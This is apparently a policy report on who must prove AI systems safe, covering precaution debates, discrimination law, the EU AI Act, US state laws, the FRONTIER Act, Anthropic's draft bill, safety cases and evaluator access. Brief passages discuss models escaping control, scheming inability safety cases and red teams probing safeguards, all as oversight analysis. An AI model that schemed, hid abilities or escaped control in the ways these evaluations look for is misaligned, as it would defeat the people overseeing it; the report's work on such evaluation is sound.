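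Other writers think the danger from AI justifies action now. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. A Lawfare essay supports a "maximin" approach, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

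The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a simple example of maximin. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take the second, since an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls, thinks the approach works best when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people care little about what they would give up. He adds that the threat has to be realistic. Druzin and colleagues say that people generally agree the risk is above zero, but that isn't enough by Gardiner's standard, because the same is true of a great many technologies.

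The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that people care so little about what they would give up. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), he argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He notes that earlier writers applied the argument for eliminating worst cases to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. If AI could help to find a treatment for a deadly disease, some patients would die waiting if it were delayed. Nobody could name them, so a regulator would probably hear much less about them than about the victims of a bad release.

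Sunstein's point is strongest against precautions that would stop AI development altogether. It is weaker against a two-month delay to repeat a test, which gives up only two months of benefits and may prevent a disaster.

A standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Blackwelder's standard can't be met, because no test with less than perfect sensitivity can bring the probability of danger to zero. A ban may still be the right policy, but its supporters should argue for it openly, as Bengio and colleagues do. Similarly, if critics have to prove that a catastrophe will happen before anyone may restrict a model, the developer can do as it likes. Whoever sets a standard should be able to describe evidence that would meet it.

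### Drugs and chemicals

The United States long treated chemicals differently from drugs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk. To make a company test a chemical, the EPA generally needed some evidence that it might be dangerous, which was hard to get without testing it. Companies that knew little about their products therefore had a reason not to learn more.

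The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that gentler measures would be inadequate. In 2016, Congress changed the law to require the EPA to decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company can sell it. The European Union has gone further since 2007, requiring companies to supply safety data on most chemicals they make or import in quantity, on the principle of "no data, no market".

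Drug approval has produced much better evidence, but the delay has harmed some patients. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA because people were dying while they waited for new drugs. In 1992, the agency began to approve some drugs for serious illnesses based on a substitute measure, such as a blood count, as long as the company carried out further trials. The release rule would lead to the same policy, since a patient who will soon die without treatment has less to lose from a drug that turns out to be harmful.

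Kaur draws two lessons from medicine for AI testing. After failures such as thalidomide, doctors still saw value in trials, but they came to accept that a trial supports only as strong a claim as its size and design allow. They also learned that a substitute measure is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients who will take the drug. AI developers who rely on proxy tasks have seldom been able to show that those tasks predict the outcomes that matter.

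Drug approval works partly because a company asks to sell a particular drug for a particular illness. The maker of a hiring tool could similarly test the tool on applicants for the kind of job it is meant for. A general-purpose AI model is more like an industrial chemical, because it has so many uses that nobody can test them all. But regulators had tens of thousands of chemicals to deal with, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A regulator could realistically examine each of those models before release, even if it could not examine everything people later do with them.

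Several companies may share responsibility for a finished product, as when an employer buys hiring software from a vendor that built it on another company's AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak safety requirement can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the company building on the AI model. The AI model's maker spends less on safety because it knows the other company will have to meet the requirement. Suitable requirements on both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. The paper studies minimum levels of safety, not duties to supply evidence, but an AI model's maker could likewise leave the testing to its customers.

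### One rule for discrimination and catastrophe?

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, count both mass discrimination and weapons of mass destruction among intolerable risks. Their first draft defined such risks only in terms of dangerous capabilities and malicious use. After consulting other experts, they added harms that build up across society as companies use AI in important decisions. They recommend a margin of safety for both kinds of risk and erring on the side of safety when evidence is limited. Wasil and colleagues also include both, but their illustrative limit for a widespread increase in discrimination is 1 in 10,000, ten times their limit for biological weapons.

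The release rule can cover both, but a more lenient limit does not always make the evidence easier to supply. Suppose that half of all hiring tools treat some group unfairly, and that using an unfair tool does four times as much harm as using a fair one does good. The limit on the chance that a tool is unfair is then 20%. If a tool passes an audit with 60% sensitivity, that chance is still 30%, which is above the limit. An audit with 95% sensitivity lowers it to 5%. The stakes are far lower than with a weapon, but unfairness is so common in this example that a weak audit cannot justify using the tool.

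Adding up gains and losses is not enough to judge discrimination. If a tool saves employers $10 million and costs unfairly rejected applicants $1 million, the net gain is $9 million, but the applicants have still been wronged and receive none of the savings. Most people would not accept this in return for a larger profit. A minimum level of fair treatment for every group, like the one Himmelreich and colleagues suggest, protects people better than a test of net gain.

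The two harms also differ in how much anyone can learn after release. An employer can record whom its software selects, compare the groups every month and stop using the software if a disparity appears. Some applicants will have missed out on jobs by then, and compensation may not make up for it, but the damage is limited and the employer will know far more than before. If an AI model helps someone start a pandemic, withdrawing the model cannot limit the damage.

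In both cases, the company should have to supply the evidence, because it has the system and the data and makes the money. It should not decide how much evidence is enough. For hiring software, it is reasonable to allow limited use after a good audit while the company collects results from real applicants. For a model that might be near a catastrophic threshold, the developer should have to delay release until the evidence meets the standard. A developer whose model is plainly weaker than others already in wide use should have to prove much less, since withholding it would prevent very little harm.

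## Where do current laws and bills place the burden?

No US law in force requires an AI developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Anyone who wants to stop the developer or win compensation has to make a case after the release. European law requires much more evidence from companies in advance, but usually lets them judge it themselves. The most detailed rules about who has to prove what come from discrimination law, because courts have spent decades deciding when the burden should shift from one side to the other.

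### Proving discrimination in the United States

An American employer can break the law by using a selection method that disadvantages one group, even if nobody meant it to. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court first accepted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than White ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work.

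A claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on job discrimination, now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would have met the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

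Each side has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, the usual standard in a civil case. In 1989, the Supreme Court decided that an employer only had to offer some evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. Congress put the burden of proof back on employers in 1991.

The first step usually requires statistics, and courts often look for a difference of at least two standard deviations from what chance would produce. In the earlier example of software that selected 30 of 100 men and 12 of 50 women, the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the difference is about 2.4. The impact ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but probably only the larger employer would have to justify its software. An employer with few applicants could use unfair software for years without anyone being able to prove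 it.

The second step is to determine whether the software picks people who are better at the job. The researchers who audited pymetrics left this question out, so a company that passed their audit could still lose in court if its ratios were poor for a particular employer. At the third step, an applicant could try to show that the vendor had another version of its model that was about as accurate and had a smaller disparity. Developers can often produce several such versions, but an outsider would normally need a lawsuit to get access to them.

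Title VII helps applicants a little when selection software is opaque. If an applicant can show that the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the court can treat the whole process as one practice. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a disparate-impact claim against the software company Workday, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software.

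The federal government has mostly stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give these cases low priority, with the aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Later that year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints.

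An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue, and the three steps haven't changed. But the first step is expensive, and a burden of proof is much harder to meet for one rejected applicant than for a government with investigators and statisticians. The agency that could demand an employer's records without suing has largely withdrawn.

### Proving discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes it easier to shift the burden of proof to the employer. A claimant must establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that there was none, or that a neutral rule with unequal effects served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. National courts decide which facts are enough to raise the presumption, so the standard varies between countries.

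The EU's highest court has twice considered employers who kept their methods secret. In one case, Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid its workers supplements for qualities such as flexibility, but the workers could not tell how it calculated them. Men earned nearly 7% more than women on average. The court ruled in 1989 that if women show that their average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, an employer with such an opaque pay system has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

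In 2012, the court considered the case of Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview. It ruled that she had no right to see the file of the person hired, but that the company's refusal to give her any information could count towards the presumption of discrimination.

Both rulings fit hiring software well, though neither involved it. An American applicant who can't get data usually fails at the first step. In Europe, courts can count the company's silence as part of the evidence against it, which gives an employer a reason to test its software and keep the results.

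### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It treats software for decisions such as hiring, credit and access to public benefits as high-risk. The provider, normally the company that develops the software, must manage its risks, examine the training data for likely biases, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the software, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, and must show that it does if a national authority asks and gives a reason.

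So the provider has the burden of proof and can't sell the product until the assessment is finished. But for hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The Act also sets no maximum disparity, a weakness it shares with New York City's Local Law 144. A provider could find a gap between men and women, write down why it considers the gap acceptable, and put the software on the market. An authority could disagree and order changes or a withdrawal, but only after examining the software.

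These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Separate rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. This reverses the usual burden, since the computing power used in training is enough to trigger the presumption before anyone has tested the model.

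The reversal has limited consequences. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand information, run its own evaluations and restrict or recall a model.

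A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to allow a margin for error. They also promise to send the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it, or sometimes up to 15 working days later. The public could therefore be using a model before the regulator has the evidence that it is safe.

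### When a product causes injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation after a product has caused harm. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. In several situations, though, the court must presume part of this unless the company disproves it.

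Suppose that an app recommends an insulin dose and its user ends up in hospital. The court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose;
- the user shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury; or
- the user shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

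A further rule is aimed at products as complicated as AI. If the user would still find it excessively difficult, for technical reasons, to prove the defect or the cause, they only have to show that the one they cannot prove is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

A company's negative test results don't automatically protect it. It can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has opted out of this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company can't rely on weak tests that found nothing. The company also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

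These rules would help someone injured by an AI system, but not someone it unfairly turns down for a job. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The Commission had also proposed rules to make it easier to claim for other harm from AI, including discrimination, but withdrew them in 2025.

### State laws on the most capable models

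California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation.

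When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing. The law does turn promises into legal duties, but it lets each developer decide which thresholds to use, how to test for them and how good the evidence must be. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It can therefore break the law by lying about a finding of no danger, but probably not by sincerely relying on a weak one.

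The duty to follow a published framework also has the awkward side effect of making stricter promises legally riskier. A developer that promises to hold back any model it can't show to be below a threshold could be fined for breaking that promise, while a developer that promises only to consider the evidence faces much less risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California does, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

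California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed a similar ban, a 2024 bill that would have stopped developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Both states considered making release depend on the level of risk, but settled for requiring developers to explain themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add outside evaluators and a power to stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and the bill's referral to two House committees.

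Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report by the time it releases the model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed evaluator with full access to the developer's records, staff and systems.

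The evaluator judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the size and probability of each. This test is very close to the simple rule for release in the previous section, and it also ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. The bill gives no instructions for cases where there is too little evidence to tell whether the benefits or the risk is larger. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for assessments and could fill some of these gaps.

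A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition sets no minimum probability for a material risk, so an official and a developer could disagree about whether the 9.5% chance of danger in the earlier example would count.

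When counting added risk, the definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. So a developer could not defend its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives them too. This avoids the problem of risk growing through many small increases, each of which looks harmless compared with the last.

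Several provisions deal with the quality of negative findings. An evaluator that learns its favourable assessment of a model no longer holds, perhaps because the model has gained new abilities, has seven days to report this. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it shows that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer ignored it. Evaluators would therefore have a strong reason not to miss problems. They would have much less to fear from victims, who could sue only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

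Even so, an evaluator could not stop a release. It would have to report at least every six months, but the reports are not tied to particular models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 two months apart, and at that pace a developer could release two or three models between reports. If the evaluator finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe how it plans to address it, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on the response. The bill has fines for failing to respond but none specifically for a response the evaluator considers inadequate, though later regulations could require some corrections.

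A large developer would have to file its contact details and ownership and pay a fee to operate a model legally, but oddly, it could still operate one in which its evaluator had found a serious weakness.

The exception is an emergency, when an evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluator then has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue a two-stage order requiring the developer to suspend the model, including any use inside the company.

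The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, before completing any technical assessment. Normally the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires after at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force during the court's review unless the court suspends it.

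The government would thus have the burden of proof throughout, but a fairly light one at first. It could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days under a provisional and a final order. If it had not made a new finding by then, the developer could resume, even if nobody had shown that the model was safe.

The Secretary, or someone the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing on the Secretary's own order. A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. This process would be quick, which matters in an emergency, but it would give a hostile administration a way to threaten a company.

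King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing risks from frontier AI. He likes that it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law, which lets methods improve. But according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill also aims to displace state laws, namely SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. States could still apply civil rights laws to companies that use AI systems, so the bill would leave most of the law on biased hiring software in place.

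### Anthropic's draft bill

Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating, which put its ideas into legal language. The bill would make the government's task much harder than the FRONTIER Act would.

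Both proposals use thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in how the government could act on a danger (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
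| What the government must show | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, at a hearing after the provisional order | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk, before the court acts |
| How a court treats the government's view | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
| Who can be an evaluator | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |

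Hashim explains that the draft would require the Commerce Department to make its own detailed case rather than just pass on an evaluator's warning, and that the court would not defer to the evaluator either. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The court would still have to consider that danger when deciding whether there was an imminent risk, but the explicit instruction to weigh the harm from blocking the model favours the developer.

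Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft bars developers from making an evaluator's pay depend on the result, but the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that evaluators who want to be hired again may still be lenient. Hashim also criticises the draft because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He says it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

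Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a public post, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He also promised to revise the wording that would override state laws.

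Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a dangerous workplace does not threaten irreversible harm on the scale that an AI model might. Even for workplaces, he noted, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. He thinks the government has already done this once, with Claude Fable 5, but in an improvised way that did lasting damage. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

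Mowshowitz has the better argument about timing. The evidence for an imminent danger will usually be incomplete, as it was when OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and the developer will hold most of it. A department that has to convince a sceptical judge before it can act would probably lose some cases in which it was right. Anthropic is more persuasive about the risk of abuse, which Mowshowitz also takes seriously. A short provisional order followed by prompt review from an independent judge would address much of both concerns. The FRONTIER Act provides for the short order, but its judicial review comes too late.

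### Amodei's proposals

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's draft in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, calls this wait a speed limit and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Parekh describes the plan as a federal floor that states could build on, which is quite different from the draft's approach to state laws.

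The waiting period is the most unusual part, because it starts without anyone having to prove anything. A developer would have to wait even if its tests had found no danger and it had a good argument that the tests were right. That gives outsiders time to check a negative finding before much depends on it. If the developer may continue as soon as the wait ends, the rule would work like the US drug law of 1938, and evaluators who had not finished would have to persuade the government to step in. The wait applies to building new models, so it would not by itself delay a public release.

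Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. That suspicion is reasonable for a licensing scheme that only rich companies could afford, but less so for the waiting period, which would slow the leading developers most, including Anthropic.

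None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Some states are trying the courts instead. Lau and colleagues mention that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would put the burden on the developer before development begins.

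### What happens if nobody finishes the test

The table compares what follows from a finding of harm or danger with what follows if there is no clear finding either way.

| Law or proposal | After a finding of harm or danger | Without a clear finding |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law | The employer must justify the practice | The employer can keep using it |
| EU discrimination law | The employer must prove that it did not discriminate | The employer can keep using it, but secrecy can count against it in court |
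| EU AI Act, hiring software | The provider must fix or withdraw the product | The provider can't sell it until it has completed its own assessment |
| EU AI Act, largest models | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model | The developer has a duty to evaluate the model but needs no permission to release it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company pays compensation | The injured person gets nothing, unless a presumption applies |
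| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer publishes the result and follows its own framework | The developer can release the model if its framework allows it |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer must respond, and the government can suspend the model in an emergency | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | The government can ask a court to block the model in an emergency | The developer can release the model |

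Under the American laws and bills, a lack of evidence nearly always favours the company. Under European law, a company's silence sometimes counts against it. But only the European rules for high-risk systems require a company to finish an assessment before selling, and the company decides when that assessment is complete.

American law is also stricter in one respect about hiring software than about models that might help someone build a weapon. Once an applicant shows a large enough disparity, the employer has to justify the software or lose the case. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the software is useless or that the employer meant harm. No comparable rule applies to a developer whose tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. SB 53 requires the developer to publish that result and follow whatever its own framework prescribes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would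 also have to answer their evaluator, but the government would still have to show an imminent catastrophic risk before it could suspend the model.

A law could treat the two the same way. If a licensed evaluator reported that it could not rule out a catastrophic capability, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before releasing the model. OpenAI did roughly this voluntarily with GPT-6 Astra, in less than four weeks. The process would take longer if the developer had to convince someone else, and a cautious evaluator might report doubts about nearly every new model. The law would therefore need to specify what evidence is sufficient, just as discrimination law sets a test of whether a practice is related to the job.

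## What would make a negative finding strong enough to rely on?

Before a regulator can make developers justify a release, somebody has to work out what counts as a good justification. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Turning a test result into an argument

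Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that companies could follow every design rule without properly assessing their own systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In its example, the objective is a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use, monitored by an AI assistant that reports suspicious activity to staff. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

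Under this approach, a developer must show both that a model is below a capability threshold and that models below the threshold are safe enough to release. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic would have to explain why its safeguards are enough for a model that might help a weapons team a good deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

An inability argument claims that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to build one. A red team works out how attackers, or the model itself, could cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. It then designs proxy tasks that the model must be able to do for those plans to work. The argument requires that the model still fails these tasks after the developer has trained it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.

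The hardest part for the developer is showing that this kind of training reliably brings out an ability the model has, that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans, and that the model will stay incapable for the whole deployment window, the period for which the developer wants to offer it. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team probably won't find the best possible tools for an attack. The developer can argue instead that better tools would make little difference, or promise to watch for them and reassess.

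Developers can assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window. If a case depends on five independent claims and the developer wants at most a 0.1% chance that at least one is false, it would have to be 99.98% sure of each. Nobody can be that sure that a red team has thought of everything. The developer could accept more doubt, since a false claim need not lead to a catastrophe, but it would then have to estimate how often a false claim would lead to one.

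An argument that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe also depends on a negative finding. In the version Clymer and colleagues describe, the red team must try and fail to get past the safeguards, and the developer must show that the red team was good enough.

A developer that writes its own safety case also wants a particular conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, instead of justifying a finished product. Safety cases ought to work that way, but a company in a hurry can still write one the week before a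 release.

Clymer and colleagues suggest having someone write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The reviewer would then read it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides. This would help most if the people writing the risk case had the same access to the model as the developer's staff.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners think they work. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while deceiving people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports gaps that were important given how much depended on the decision, and attributes them to the state of the field. The safety case was too weak to rely on, but the reviewers could find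 the gaps because Google DeepMind had written its argument down. They worried that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, which is a good reason to make sharing them compulsory.

### Stating the assumptions and the results

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with reasons for believing them, and that outside experts judge those reasons. If the reasons are inadequate, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond how it performed on the tests. For high-risk systems, regulation could then require that development stop.

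Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, given enough expertise. They currently see no way to justify the assumptions about AI systems that act on their own, so their rule would stop the development of high-risk systems of that kind. Someone who rejects such a ban could still support publishing the assumptions, because readers would learn which part of an argument is weakest.

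Some of the assumptions concern future models. A developer that tests for early warning signs assumes it can forecast how fast abilities will grow, but developers have no track record of such forecasts. They could build one by publishing a forecast with each release and scoring it when the next model comes out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks for such predictions. It sets 28 criteria for how developers report standardised tests of chemical and biological abilities. A reviewer gives each report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The criteria include which version of the model the developer tested, how hard it tried to elicit the ability, how many times it ran the test and how well people do on it.

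The most useful criterion for negative findings is whether the developer decided before the test which scores would rule a capability in or out. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test about fixing failed laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would lead to further tests. Without this commitment, a developer whose model scored 62% could decide afterwards that the threshold should have been 65%.

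STREAM also calls for developers to report what would have changed their conclusion. Mowshowitz could not find this in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2. For studies with human participants, which this version of STREAM does not fully cover, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly recommends registering the study plan in advance. It also recommends publishing results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, because a strict correction can hide a real danger.

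STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues intend this, and they warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. The standard is useful because clear reporting lets readers see that a test was bad.

Publishing details can also help attackers, for example by showing which pathogens a model knows most about. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer leave out such details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it received them. The public then has to trust that body, which is better than trusting the developer alone.

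### Who does the checking

Outside evaluators often have too little time to do more than look for obvious problems. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

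Evaluators also need to see more than a model's answers. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Evaluators who can see these probabilities can calculate that a model would give a particular short answer 1 time in 10,000. Without the probabilities, they would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. The calculation works less well for long answers, because a model could word them in countless ways. With deeper access, evaluators can also train the model themselves or examine its internal workings to find abilities that don't show up in its answers to ordinary questions.

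Someone with this much access could leak trade secrets or methods of attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts, as companies in other industries do. These precautions take staff time, but the risk is a better reason to choose evaluators carefully than to keep them out.

Access does not make an auditor independent. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) review auditing in other fields and argue that an audit may be no better than a company's own if the company chooses and pays the auditor, controls the scope and has little obligation to act on the results. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor knows less about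 the company.

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay, as in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. They also want an oversight board that can discipline bad auditors. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, would have such a board update the standards too. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images. A standard fixed at the start of that year would have missed much of what the product could do by the end. A permanent board could keep up, but frequent changes would make it harder to compare one year's audits with the next, and the industry might gain too much influence over the board.

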